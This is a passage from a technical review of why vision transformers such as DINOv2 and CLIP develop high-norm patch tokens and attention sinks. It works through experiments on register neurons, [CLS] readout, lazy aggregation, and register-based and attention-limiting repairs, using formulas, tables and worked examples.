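3. Adding the residual connections gives Layer(x) ≈ x + Ax + b + C(x + Ax + b) + d = Ex + f. Here E = (I + C)(I + A), and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.
4. Multiplying the matrices of all layers up to layer i gives Gᵢ = EᵢEᵢ₋₁…E₀. The predicted direction is the leading left singular vector of Gᵢ, which is the direction of the output that Gᵢ stretches most.

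After layer 20, the prediction was very close to the average direction of the real high-norm tokens. It was less accurate between layers 15 and 19, where these tokens first appear. Because the calculation uses no image, the close match after layer 20 is strong evidence that the shared direction comes from the weights.

However, the same matrices apply to every patch token, so the derivation cannot explain why only a few tokens in each image grow so long. It also does not show that those tokens have lost their information about the image. In the power-method example, the second coordinates are still 3 and −2 after ten multiplications, but the first coordinate has become so large that this difference barely affects the angle between the vectors.

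### Nearly parallel vectors can hold different information

Lappe and Giese (2025) explained why probes and cosine similarity had led to opposite conclusions. They studied the version of DINOv2-g with registers and compared the register with the largest norm across images in the second-to-last layer. Its average cosine similarity between images was 0.9989. A few huge coordinates dominated the vector and largely determined this similarity.

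For example, suppose the token is (500, 3, 1) for one image and (500, −2, 4) for another. The dot product is 250,000 − 6 + 4 = 249,998 and the product of the lengths is about 250,015, so the cosine similarity is about 0.9999. Without the first coordinate, the vectors are (3, 1) and (−2, 4), and their cosine similarity is −2/√200, or about −0.14.

Layer normalisation is applied to these raw vectors before attention, and Lappe and Giese found that it scaled down the huge coordinates. The key and value matrices can then give those coordinates little or no weight. In the example, a value matrix that gives no weight to the first coordinate passes on (3, 1) for one image and (−2, 4) for the other. A linear probe can also give that coordinate no weight, so it can find information about the image in tokens that look identical when compared by angle.

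The measurements in *SINDER* suggest that high-norm tokens could differ enough between images to hold information about them. These tokens had an average length of 434, and two vectors of that length at an angle of 5.5 degrees are about 42 apart. Normal tokens in the same model had an average length of 57.6, so the part of a high-norm token that differs between images could be nearly three-quarters as long as a normal token. That part would have less effect inside an attention layer, because layer normalisation scales high-norm tokens down.

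Linear probes confirm that these tokens hold information about the image. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang and colleagues trained such probes to predict ImageNet classes from single tokens of DINOv2-L.

| Token | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| [CLS] token | 85.6 |
| High-norm token | 84.5 |
| Test-time register | 84.5 |
| Trained register | 83.1 |
| Patch token from the centre of the image | 73.3 |

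The central patch is a harder comparison than a random one because it is more likely to show the subject of the photograph. Jiang and colleagues added an extra token, the test-time register, to the trained model and moved the high-norm activity into it. The register was untrained and started as a vector of zeros, so its information about the class must have come from the other tokens.

A vector that was identical for every image would give 0.1% accuracy on 1,000 equally common classes. The tokens therefore hold facts about the image, and the claim that they contain almost none is wrong, although the network may not use those facts.

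Lappe and Giese looked for signs that the models use their registers by restricting attention in the last layer. They let the [CLS] token attend only to registers or only to patches, then checked how well the output preserved the usual pattern of similarities between images. Patches alone reproduced the pattern almost perfectly in the Small and Base models, but in the giant model, registers alone came closer than patches alone.

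This suggests that the large model's registers supply information about the image, but the output would vary between images even if the registers never changed. The [CLS] query differs from image to image, so each head mixes the four registers in different proportions. This alternative explanation is hard to dismiss because the giant model kept its accuracy with fixed registers in the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

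There is also little evidence that registers contain information useful for classification that the other tokens lack. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained a classifier on the [CLS] token joined to the average of the patch tokens, then added the four registers. Accuracy went from 82.28% to 82.12% in DINOv2-S, from 85.07% to 84.92% in DINOv2-B and from 86.62% to 86.74% in DINOv2-L. In DINOv2-L, the registers and patch average without the [CLS] token did nearly as well, at 86.58%, but it is unclear how much the registers contributed because they did not report results for the patch average alone.

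### What the network loses without them

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the network needs high-norm tokens by preventing them from forming. They had identified a small set of "register neurons" whose strong activation produces these tokens, and they set those neurons to zero in OpenCLIP-B. In zero-shot classification on ImageNet, where the model matches each image to a class name from a list without training on labelled examples, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%.

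The same researchers then kept the register neurons at zero, averaged the keys and values of a test-time register over 1,000 images, and gave each head the result as a constant extra k′ and v′ in the formula above. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, and no high-norm tokens appeared in any layer. For this task, the heads in OpenCLIP-B needed something to attend to, but it could be the same for every image.

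OpenCLIP may fit the fixed-signal reading especially well because, as Darcet and colleagues noticed, its outliers are not visible in the values. Jiang and colleagues found that the value matrix filtered out much of the background noise. This is likely because the outliers lie in the null space of the value matrix, the set of vectors that the matrix turns into zero. A probe could then read the image's class from a high-norm token even though attention passed on almost none of that information. Removing the token would still do harm, because the heads would have to shift its share of attention to other tokens and take in their content.

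Jiang and colleagues called the attention bias a preliminary method and reported it only for OpenCLIP-B. For DINOv2-L, they tried to replace the four trained registers with a single token that kept, in each coordinate, the entry with the largest absolute value among the four. In the last layer, the vectors this token passed to the other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.834 with what the four registers had passed on together. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the main role of trained registers may be to hold large activations, but that registers probably do something else too.

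*SINDER* includes a repair that removes high-norm tokens from DINOv2-g by retraining a small part of the network. Wang and colleagues first tried capping the singular values of the weight matrices, which set how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs. The high norms shrank, but low caps also damaged the rest of the features. They therefore had the network learn new singular values:

- For each training image, the method finds the first layer with at least three high-norm tokens. It identifies them by how closely they line up with the predicted direction for that layer.
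- Each of these tokens gets a target, which is a weighted average over the three-by-three block of patches around it. Patches that line up less with the predicted direction count for more.
- Training reduces the distance between the tokens and their targets. It changes only the singular values in the ten layers leading up to the affected one and leaves the query and key matrices alone.

The repair took 30,000 unlabelled images and about six hours on one graphics processor. Segmentation with a linear layer on ADE20K improved from 48.8 to 51.1 mIoU, while linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet fell from 86.5% to 86.3%. The tight limits on training mattered, because when Wang and colleagues trained the singular values and biases of all linear layers, nearest-neighbour accuracy fell from 83.5% to 6.6%.

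DINOv2-g can therefore classify images almost as well without high-norm patch tokens, provided that it can adjust. This does not settle what the tokens did before, because the network may have moved their function elsewhere during the repair, whether that was storing information or acting as a bias.

### Sinks that do nothing and sinks that broadcast

Under the fixed-signal reading, a head can use an attention sink either to add almost nothing to the other tokens or to add the same substantial vector to all of them. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a no-operation sink and the second a broadcast sink. The two look alike in an attention map, but a broadcast sink has a longer value vector.

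A no-operation sink must have a short value. Suppose a head gives at least a share 1 − ε of its attention to the sink, and its output is no longer than δ. If the longest value in the head has length V, the other tokens can contribute at most εV, which limits how much of the sink's value they can cancel out. The length of the sink's value can therefore be at most

(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With 99% of the attention on the sink, an output no longer than 0.05 and V = 8, the limit is about 0.13.

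Fesser and colleagues produced both kinds of sink in small models trained on artificial tasks. In one task, a head had to leave some tokens unchanged and alter others. The tokens to be left unchanged gave 99.3% of their attention to a sink whose value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary value vectors. In the other task, a model had to copy the content of one token to all the rest. The sink's value vector was about as long as the others, and every token received nearly the same vector.

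They then applied the length test to trained vision transformers. They classed a sink as no-operation if its value was at most 0.2 times as long as the average value in the same head, and as broadcast if it was at least 0.5 times as long. DINOv2-g had both kinds. No-operation sinks were concentrated in the early and middle layers, and broadcast sinks in the deeper ones. In the version with registers, the registers took over most of the attention that sinks receive. Most register sinks were no-operation, and a smaller group broadcast. Because every head has its own value matrix, the same token can in principle do nothing in one head and broadcast in another.

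A long value vector shows that a sink sends a signal, but the signal could be a summary of the image or a constant. To find out which, Fesser and colleagues changed the sinks in trained models and measured how much the final-layer patch tokens changed.

| Change | No-operation sinks | Broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | Little effect | Large effect |
| Use a sink's value from another image | Little effect | Much smaller effect than an ordinary token's value |
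| Use an ordinary token's value | Large effect | Large effect |
| Remove attention to the sink | Large effect | Large effect |

Broadcast sinks matter to the network, but which image their value comes from matters much less. Fesser and colleagues concluded that these sinks send largely the same signal for every image, at least in the heads they tested.

The small part that does vary could still matter for harder tasks. The replacement experiments on vision models measured either ImageNet accuracy or the overall change in patch tokens. A better test would use a dataset such as Aircraft, where high-norm tokens had a much larger advantage over normal ones. If replacing the high-norm tokens with their averages did not substantially reduce accuracy there either, it would be much harder to argue that the network relies on them to store facts about the image.

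## How does global information get into a background patch?

A patch token can take in information from the rest of the image only through attention, because the MLP processes each token separately. The MLP can make the vector for a patch of sky much longer, but it cannot add information about a dog elsewhere in the image unless attention has already brought it to the token. Explaining why a vector grows long therefore does not by itself explain how it comes to hold global information.

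Three research groups have each explained part of the process. Jiang and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found the neurons that make the vectors long. Ma and colleagues studied [CLS] readout, in which a patch copies in global information by attending to the [CLS] token. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that the cause lies in training, where models learn to represent an image's subject through its plentiful background patches because this is the easiest way to get the label right. They call this lazy aggregation.

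### The neurons that make the vectors long

An MLP computes a few thousand numbers from each token, called neuron activations. Each neuron also has a fixed vector of weights. The MLP multiplies each neuron's vector by its activation and adds up the results:

MLP(z) = a₁(z)d₁ + a₂(z)d₂ + … + b

Here aₙ(z) is the activation of neuron n for token z, dₙ is the neuron's vector, and b is a constant. The residual connection adds this sum to the token, so a neuron with a very high activation moves the token far in one fixed direction.

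Jiang and colleagues ran OpenCLIP-B on 1,000 ImageNet images and recorded the largest patch norm after every attention step and every MLP. The norm jumped at the MLP in layer 6, counting from 0, and [CLS] began to concentrate its attention on single patches right afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP had consistently high activations on the patch token with the largest norm. The same neurons were active at the other high-norm positions and almost nowhere else. In DINOv2-L, the jump came at the MLP in layer 17, where fewer than 25 neurons stood out.

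They then wrote a procedure that finds these register neurons automatically:

1. Run the model on M images. In each image i, list the set Oᵢ of positions whose token norms exceed a threshold.
2. For every neuron up to a chosen layer, average its activation over the positions in Oᵢ, then average the result over all images.
3. Return the k neurons with the highest averages.

The score of neuron n is therefore

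score(n) = (1/M) Σᵢ (1/|Oᵢ|) Σₚ aₙ(i, p), with p running over Oᵢ

If a neuron has activations of 8 and 6 at the two high-norm positions in one image, and 9 at the only such position in another, its score is the average of the two image means, (7 + 9)/2 = 8. For OpenCLIP-B, Jiang and colleagues used a threshold of 75, searched layers 0 to 5 and kept ten neurons. For DINOv2-L, they used a threshold of 150, searched up to layer 17 and kept 45.

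A high score only shows that a neuron is active where the high-norm tokens are. To test whether the neurons cause these tokens, the researchers edited the activations while the model was running. For each register neuron, they copied its highest activation in the image to a randomly chosen patch and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch became the high-norm token and received the strong [CLS] attention, while the original high-norm tokens no longer had high norms. By choosing several patches, they could arrange the bright spots in any pattern, including a heart.

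Two control experiments used random neurons instead of register neurons, with the same number in each layer. One moved the random neurons' own highest activations to the chosen patch, and the other gave them the high activations of the register neurons. Neither made the patch's token long, so the direction of a neuron's vector matters as well as its activation. In OpenCLIP-B, the vectors of several register neurons have large entries in the same few coordinates, such as 408 and 579, so their effects add up. This fits the finding by Sun and colleagues that massive activations always occur in the same coordinates.

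The experiment shows that register neurons determine where high-norm tokens form. But because it overrides the positions where these neurons would normally activate, it does not explain what activates them on a blank patch in an ordinary run. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that they had not studied the role of attention layers or position embeddings.

The neurons also cannot be the main source of the global information. A linear probe can predict an image's class from a test-time register, but in DINOv2-L the activations copied into that register amount to only 45 numbers per image. Most of the information therefore probably reached the register through attention.

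### [CLS] readout rises before the norms do

In DINOv2-L, the patches that develop high norms in layer 17 already differ from the others a few layers earlier. Ma and colleagues selected background patches that receive strong attention from [CLS] and traced them back through the network. In layer 15, these patches gave 40% of their own attention to [CLS]. The table shows the order of events in three models.

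| Model | Readout rises | Norms rise | [CLS] attention to these patches rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | Layers 13–15 | Around layer 17 | Layers 18–20 |
| DINOv2-g | From layer 12, with a peak at 16–17 | From layer 17 | After the norms |
| OpenCLIP-L | From layer 8 | Around layer 10 | After the norms |

The layer at which norms rise in DINOv2-L matches the one that Jiang and colleagues found. Fesser and colleagues saw a similar shift in which token receives the most attention. In DINOv2-L, DINOv2-g and a Large OpenCLIP model, the [CLS] token receives the most attention in early layers, and a patch token does in deeper ones.

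To test whether the readout causes the later changes, Ma and colleagues limited it. Let A_iC be the attention that patch i gives to [CLS], A_ij the attention it gives to any other token j, and Ω the highest readout allowed. In every layer, they replaced the weights with

Ã_iC = min(A_iC, Ω)

Ã_ij = A_ij × (1 − min(A_iC, Ω)) / (1 − A_iC)

Suppose a patch gives 0.40 of its attention to [CLS] and 0.36 and 0.24 to two other tokens. A cap of 0.1 lowers the [CLS] weight to 0.1, and the formula multiplies the other two weights by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, to 0.54 and 0.36, so that all three still sum to one. The formula does not directly change the attention that [CLS] gives to the patches.

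Ma and colleagues ran DINOv2-L on 100 images with progressively tighter caps. They measured norms after the second-to-last layer and [CLS] attention in the last layer.

| Cap on readout | Norm of selected patches | Norm of other background patches | Share of [CLS] attention on selected patches | Share on objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523.0 | 53.8 | 0.286 | 0.415 |
| 0.3 | 354.3 | 52.6 | 0.247 | 0.410 |
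| 0.2 | 288.8 | 51.8 | 0.216 | 0.419 |
| 0.1 | 173.1 | 50.3 | 0.139 | 0.450 |
| 0 | 124.1 | 49.3 | 0.115 | 0.450 |

Each tighter cap reduced both the norms and the attention share. With no readout at all, the norm was 76% lower and the share 60% lower. This is good evidence that direct attention to [CLS] helps produce high-norm tokens. It cannot be the only cause in this model, because with the pathway closed, the selected patches still had 2.5 times the norm of the other background patches.

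Ma and colleagues selected the patches once, using the unmodified model, so the table would also look like this if the network had given other patches large norms instead. That is unlikely, because replacements with norms in the hundreds would have raised the average norm for the rest of the background or for objects, and both averages fell slightly.

The same test on 500 images gave very different results in the other two models. In DINOv2-g, closing the pathway reduced the norm from 478 to 53, close to the 50 of ordinary patches. In OpenCLIP-L, it fell only from 109 to 89, while ordinary patches had norms of about 24. Readout therefore seems almost essential for high norms in DINOv2-g but a minor contributor in OpenCLIP-L.

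It is less clear what the patches get from [CLS]. Ma and colleagues interpret the readout as a leak of global information, but an attention weight shows only how much of a value vector a patch takes in, and that vector may be short. Fesser and colleagues found that many attention sinks in the early and middle layers of DINOv2-g have value vectors close to zero. If [CLS] is one of these sinks, a patch could give [CLS] 40% of its attention and receive almost nothing.

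Closing the pathway would still change the patch, because the formula increases the patch's attention to every other token. A patch with an attention weight of 0.40 on [CLS] would take in about 1.7 times as much (1/0.6) from the other tokens. A better test of the leak would keep the attention weights and replace the [CLS] value with its average over many images. If the norms still rose, they would not depend on information about the particular image. With the pathway closed, a linear probe on the selected patches would show how much of their class information had come directly from [CLS].

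### A proof for a simplified network

Ma and colleagues also proved that repeated readout makes patches resemble the [CLS] token in a much simpler network. This network has attention and residual connections but no MLPs, layer normalisation or learned matrices, so each token passes on its own vector as its value. If hᵢ is the vector of patch i, c is the [CLS] vector and the weights a are attention weights, one layer changes them to

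hᵢ′ = hᵢ + a_iC c + Σⱼ a_ij hⱼ

c′ = 2c

The second equation assumes that attention returns the [CLS] vector unchanged, so adding it to itself doubles it. Proposition 1 concerns the largest distance between any patch and [CLS], relative to the length of the [CLS] vector:

ρ = maxᵢ ‖hᵢ − c‖ / ‖c‖

If every patch gives [CLS] at least a share ε of its attention in every layer, each layer multiplies ρ by at most 1 − ε/2.

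The proof starts from the difference eᵢ = hᵢ − c. Because the attention weights sum to one, subtracting c′ from hᵢ′ gives eᵢ′ = eᵢ + Σⱼ a_ij eⱼ. If the longest difference has length E, each new difference has length at most E + (1 − ε)E = (2 − ε)E. The [CLS] vector doubles in length, so the ratio of the longest difference to the length of the [CLS] vector is multiplied by at most (2 − ε)/2 = 1 − ε/2.

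At ε = 0.4, the peak readout in DINOv2-L, the factor is 0.8. For example, a patch h = (0, 10) might give 0.4 of its attention to the [CLS] vector c = (10, 0) and 0.6 to itself. After one layer, the patch is (4, 16) and [CLS] is (20, 0), so ρ has fallen from 1.41 to 1.13. The cosine similarity between the two vectors rises from 0 to 0.24 after one layer, 0.69 after three, and 0.99 after ten.

The simplifications remove much of what needs explaining. In a real model, [CLS] gets its global information from the patches, but in this network it takes in nothing from them. The proposition also treats all patches alike, and it brings their norms closer to that of [CLS] instead of making a few much larger than the rest. Ma and colleagues noted that it does not explain why particular patches are affected or why their norms grow so sharply.

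Measurements on real networks support part of the proposition. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, compared the [CLS] token with patch tokens before and after each step of DINOv2-L, averaging over 1,000 images. Attention made the two kinds of token much more similar, as the proposition predicts. But the layer normalisation before the next attention step, which the proposition leaves out, brought their similarity back to around zero or below.

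Layer normalisation can separate [CLS] from patches because their large values are in different coordinates, and it multiplies each coordinate by its own learned weight. It does not change the running total, so content from [CLS] can continue to accumulate there.

Marouani and colleagues also trained models with separate normalisation weights for [CLS] and patches. Average segmentation scores rose from 64.5 to 65.6 mIoU, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. Both models already had an attention bias to prevent high-norm tokens, so the segmentation gain suggests that processing [CLS] and patches identically loses some local detail even without those tokens.

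### Why training might favour the background

Register neurons and [CLS] readout describe what a finished network does, while lazy aggregation is a hypothesis about why training produces such a network. A label or caption applies to the whole image and does not indicate which patches show the subject. Attention lets any patch receive information from any other, and background patches often outnumber those showing the subject. Shi and colleagues argue that the model therefore spreads information about the subject into the background and builds its summary from there.

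Shi and colleagues tested this with a measure called the Patch Score, the cosine similarity between a patch's output vector and the image's summary vector. The summary vector is the final [CLS] token in a vision transformer, and the average of the features across the image in ResNet, a convolutional network with no [CLS] token. Point-in-Box is the percentage of images in which the patch with the highest Patch Score lies inside a human-drawn box around the object. They measured Point-in-Box on ImageNet validation images with only one marked object.

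| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| DINO | 71.1 | 45.3 | not tested |
| OpenCLIP | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |

Registers removed the high-norm tokens from the label-trained and OpenCLIP models but did not raise Point-in-Box. DINO never had high-norm tokens, and its score is also low. High norms therefore cannot explain why background patches resemble the summary. DINO's [CLS] attention traces objects well despite its low score, so Point-in-Box measures something different from the bright spots in attention maps.

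Shi and colleagues next removed patches from the input images of a label-trained ViT-B/16. Removing more than half of the patches, starting with those that had the highest Patch Scores, did not reduce classification accuracy and in some cases raised it by about a point. Removing the lowest-scoring patches first lowered accuracy, by up to 60% when 70% of the patches were gone.

This masking probe shows that the model does not need what the high-scoring patches looked like, since removing them did not lower accuracy. It does not support their conclusion that the model relies on the background. These patches contribute little of their own, so their resemblance to the summary probably comes from information that arrived from elsewhere. The probe does not show whether the model uses their tokens to carry this information, because removing patches before the first layer lets the network use other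 tokens instead. Testing that would require replacing the tokens in a middle layer, after they have taken in the information.

Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so a high Patch Score doesn't show which way information moved between a background patch and [CLS]. The patch may resemble [CLS] because [CLS] aggregated information from it, as lazy aggregation implies, or because the patch received information from [CLS], as in the readout account.

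Shi and colleagues also followed a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50 through training on ImageNet. The transformer's accuracy rose steadily, but its Point-in-Box score rose only from about 42% to 44% and stayed well below ResNet's. They concluded that the bias towards the background is present from the start, unlike the high norms in DINOv2, which Darcet and colleagues saw only after about a third of training. However, a patch chosen at random would fall inside the box at a rate equal to the average share of the image that the box covers. Without that figure, the nearly flat score could mean either that the model prefers the background or that its highest-scoring patch is in no particular place.

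Two further experiments changed the design of the network before training, which gives stronger evidence about causes:

- **Larger patches.** With patches of 28 by 28 pixels instead of 16 by 16, the proportion of background tokens fell by about 10%. Point-in-Box rose from 44% to 52%, but classification accuracy fell from 62% to 55%.
- **Window attention.** In a ViT-Small, the researchers restricted attention to small windows. Doing this in four layers raised Point-in-Box from 50.1% to 52.1% and lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 71.7%. Doing it in every layer raised Point-in-Box to 59.8% and lowered accuracy to 63.9%.

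The window experiment supports the claim that long-range attention increases the background bias. The patch-size experiment is harder to interpret because it also makes the grid coarser, reducing it from 196 tokens to 64. Both experiments measured Point-in-Box, not token norms. Baxevanakis and colleagues found long tokens in Swin, which uses window attention throughout, so restricting attention does not necessarily prevent them.

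A fix by Shi and colleagues gives some evidence that aggregation also affects norms. It builds the summary from selected patch outputs. In a label-trained model, it removed the high-norm tokens and raised Point-in-Box from 42.7% to 55.1%. But with this fix, training no longer directly shapes the [CLS] token into a summary that patches can read, so the readout account could also explain the result.

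One of their comparisons suggests that the background bias does not depend on patches reading a finished summary from [CLS]. They used Patch Scores from a label-trained ViT-B/32 to locate objects in VOC 2007. CorLoc was 14.1 when the model built its summary by attention and 15.3 when the summary was a plain average of all patch outputs. Choosing the seven most stable of the 49 patches for each coordinate raised it to 32.1. Location was therefore poor even when the model computed its summary only at the end, too late for patches to read it.

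### Do the three accounts conflict?

These accounts could describe one process. Training on whole-image labels would reward the network for spreading information into the background, attention to [CLS] would bring some of that information to certain patches, and register neurons would then increase the norms of those patches. Ma and colleagues place readout in earlier layers than the reliance on background patches, while Shi and colleagues find a background bias from the beginning of training. These claims are compatible because the order of layers in a trained model can differ from the order in which behaviors appear during training.

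*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing how attention and MLPs work together. In CLIP ViT-L/14, only two or three tokens per image become very long, mainly in layers 11 and 12. These tokens already attend strongly to [CLS] and to themselves in layers 9 and 10, before they lengthen, which agrees with the order Ma and colleagues found.

Lu and colleagues then turned off all attention in layers 9 to 12, so no token could receive information from [CLS] or other patches in those layers. The MLPs in layers 11 and 12 still made some tokens very long, including some that stay at ordinary length in a normal run. They concluded that processing up to layer 8 produces candidate tokens, attention in layers 9 and 10 determines which ones grow, and the later MLPs add most of the length.

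Many more tokens can become attention sinks than the model normally uses. When Lu and colleagues prevented all tokens from attending to the strongest sink, another token developed a large norm and replaced it. When they blocked that one too, a third took over. The tokens replaced each other in a roughly fixed order.

The candidates also limit each other's growth. In layers 9 and 10, the value that one candidate passes to another tends to point against the receiving token and shorten it. When Lu and colleagues removed the largest token's contribution to the others, the others grew, and the largest token, which still received their values, ended up shorter than usual. This competition helps explain why so few tokens grow long when many blank patches look alike.

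The experiment without attention shows that a token in CLIP does not need to read [CLS] in the layers where it grows. It may still need to read [CLS] earlier, because Lu and colleagues left layers 0 to 8 unchanged. The result is consistent with the small effect of closing the readout in OpenCLIP-L, which has the same architecture. In DINOv2-g, closing the readout removed nearly all the extra length, so attention to [CLS] may do more there than select among candidates.

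[CLS] may not be the best source of global information at that depth. Lu and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer of CLIP and found that, until the last layers, probes on the [CLS] token predicted an image's class less accurately than probes on the average of the normal patch tokens. The comparison favours the patch tokens because averaging pools information from many of them, but a patch that attends widely to other patches could collect similar information without [CLS].

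No one has tested whether [CLS] readout activates the register neurons. DINOv2-L is a good model for this test because readout rises in layers 13 to 15, before the norms jump at the MLP in layer 17. Ma and colleagues capped readout in every layer and did not record the register neurons. Capping it only in layers 13 to 15 and measuring those neurons in layer 17 would test the link directly. If their activations stayed high, the signal would have to reach the patches by some route other than direct attention to [CLS] in those layers.

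It is also unknown when this pathway forms during training. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) lists as open questions which circuit routes information into these tokens and when it appears. Its experiments used DINOv2-Small, a size at which Darcet and colleagues found no high-norm tokens. Ma and colleagues did not train a model from scratch with restricted readout because of the cost. Recording the readout, register-neuron activations and Patch Scores at regular points in one training run would show which changes first.

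## What do register tokens and later repairs change?

Researchers began to repair vision transformers before anyone had explained how high-norm tokens form. Darcet and colleagues based the first repair on their storage hypothesis. They added spare tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any image patch. If a large network uses a few patch tokens for something other than describing their own patches, registers should let it do so without losing any of the image.

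### Training with registers

A register token enters the network as a learned vector that is the same for every image.

1. After the patch embedding, the network adds N registers to the sequence, beside the [CLS] token. DINOv2 cuts a 224-pixel image into 256 patches, so the sequence grows from 257 tokens to 257 + N.
2. The registers go through every layer like the other tokens. They can attend to the patches and to [CLS], which can attend to them in turn.
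3. At the output, the network discards the registers. The training loss depends only on the other tokens, so it shapes the registers only through their effect on those.

Darcet and colleagues trained three models from scratch, with and without four registers. The models with registers had no high-norm patch tokens at the output. Each cell below gives the result without registers, then with them. The depth column gives the error (lower is better) of a linear layer that predicts distances in NYU Depth, a dataset of indoor scenes. The last column gives CorLoc for the object-finding method LOST.

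| Model | ImageNet (%) | ADE20K (mIoU) | Depth error | VOC 2007 (CorLoc) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III-B | 84.7 / 84.7 | 38.9 / 39.1 | 0.511 / 0.512 | 11.7 / 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 78.2 / 78.1 | 26.6 / 26.7 | 0.702 / 0.661 | 38.8 / 37.1 |
| DINOv2-L | 84.3 / 84.8 | 46.6 / 47.9 | 0.378 / 0.366 | 35.3 / 55.4 |

Registers made a large difference only to object discovery. LOST, the discovery method, starts from the patch that resembles the fewest others, so a single outlier token in the sky can put the box in the wrong place. Registers remove those tokens from DINOv2 and DeiT-III. For OpenCLIP, Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on the value vectors, where the outliers did not appear even without registers, so registers had little to fix and the score fell slightly. Even with registers, DINOv2-L scored below the 61.9 that LOST had reached with a much smaller DINO model.

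They also trained DINOv2-L with 1, 2, 8 and 16 registers. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from the attention maps, and it brought most of the gain on dense tasks such as segmentation and depth estimation, which need an answer for every part of the image. ImageNet accuracy kept improving with more registers. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation, about what you would expect from four extra tokens in a sequence of 257, and sixteen add at most 6%.

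A register takes over the role of the high-norm patches, with a probe accuracy of 71.1% on the Aircraft dataset, nearly the same as the patches' 73.3%. Accuracy on the same test hardly changed for the other tokens, going from 84.6% to 85.2% on [CLS] and from 15.5% to 14.5% on an ordinary patch. Ordinary patches also kept about as much local information, with position accuracy of 66.3% without registers and 65.8% with four.

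Registers therefore keep the network from overwriting a small share of patches, but they do not make ordinary patch tokens more local. This explains why segmentation improved by about a point at most, while LOST, which can fail because of one patch, improved by twenty points.

The segmentation gain may not be reliable. Marouani and colleagues also trained DINOv2-L on ImageNet-22k, the same larger version of ImageNet, and it scored 45.7 mIoU on ADE20K without registers and 45.6 with four. Depth error fell again with registers, from 0.389 to 0.372.

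### Adding registers to a finished model

Training a large encoder again just to add registers is expensive. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* offers a way to avoid it. The method is the same edit of register neurons that moves high-norm tokens around the image, except that the activity goes to an added token r, which the network discards at the output. For every register neuron n,

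aₙ(r) ← maxₚ aₙ(p), then aₙ(p) ← 0 for every other token p

Adding an untrained register changes none of the model's weights. In the public DINOv2-L, it raised LOST's CorLoc on VOC 2007 from 32.2 to 53.8, compared with 56.2 for the public version trained with four registers. Segmentation on ADE20K rose from 48.2 to 49.1 mIoU with either kind of register. The trained version scored 0.4 points higher on ImageNet, but Jiang and colleagues pointed out that it came from a separate training run, so the difference may have nothing to do with registers. OpenCLIP-B barely changed on any of these tests, as with trained registers.

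The extra token's starting value and the number of registers matter little. Starting the token from random numbers or the average patch gave almost the same probe results as starting it from zeros. Splitting the activity over five registers changed what they passed to the other tokens only slightly, with a cosine similarity of 0.985 to the output of a single register.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, took a route between the two, with a short round of training on unlabelled images. They made two copies of a finished model, a frozen teacher and a student with 16 new registers. The teacher processes ten versions of each image, some of them shifted by a whole number of patches or flipped. The method then moves each output token back to the place in the picture that it came from and averages the versions. Artifacts do not shift along with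 the picture, so they tend to average out, while the description of the dog's ear stays. The student learns to produce this average from one unshifted image, with the loss

L = 1 − cos(target, prediction) + MSE(target, prediction)

The first two terms compare the directions of the vectors, and the mean squared error (MSE) also compares their lengths. Training changes only the registers, the patch and position embeddings and the last attention layer. With a single register, even the worst 1% of CLIP's tokens were closer to the target than the median token was with no registers.

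For CLIP-B, segmentation on ADE20K with a linear layer rose from 34.4 to 38.1 mIoU. For DINOv2 it rose from 47.8 to 48.7.

Chen and colleagues also found that artifacts had higher norms than their surroundings in DINOv2 but generally lower ones in OpenAI's CLIP and in OpenCLIP, where other teams had found high norms. The teams probably measured norms at different points in the network. For CLIP models, Chen and colleagues mostly used the value vectors of the last attention layer as the patch features, and OpenCLIP's value matrix filters out most of what gives the outliers their high norms. Their method works in either case because it does not use norms to find artifacts, but a repair that relies on a norm threshold has to apply it at the right layer.

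### Limiting what patches read from [CLS]

Registers give the model another place to store global information. Ma and colleagues instead tried to keep that information from reaching the patches, on the theory that patches copy it from the [CLS] token. They tested three repairs. All three block all attention from patches to [CLS] when the trained model runs, and the simplest, masking, makes no other change.

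The second repair, value surgery, also edits the value vectors of the patches. Let x be the [CLS] vector that enters a head's value matrix W, and let e = Wx be the value it produces. This value is a sum of the matrix's columns, x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, so the score

sⱼ = max(0, xⱼ wⱼᵀe)

is high when column j contributes strongly in the direction of e. Ma and colleagues computed the scores on 500 ImageNet photographs and picked up to three columns per head that stood out again and again. They scaled these columns to length 1, collected them in a matrix D and changed each patch's value z to

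z̃ = z − αD[Dᵀz]₊

where [ ]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose D holds the single direction (1, 0) and a patch has the value (3, 2). With α = 1, the result is (0, 2), and the part that resembles [CLS] is gone. But Ma and colleagues used α = 2 for DINOv2-L, which gives (−3, 2), and α = 7 for OpenCLIP-L, which gives (−18, 2). These settings reverse the [CLS]-like part instead of removing it. The idea of a leak explains why removing that part would help, but not why reversing it would.

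In the third repair, the researchers fine-tuned the whole encoder with an added penalty on uneven readout. For each head, the penalty is the excess kurtosis of A_iC, the attention that patch i gives to [CLS], whenever that is positive:

max(0, mean[(A_iC − μ)⁴] / σ⁴ − 3)

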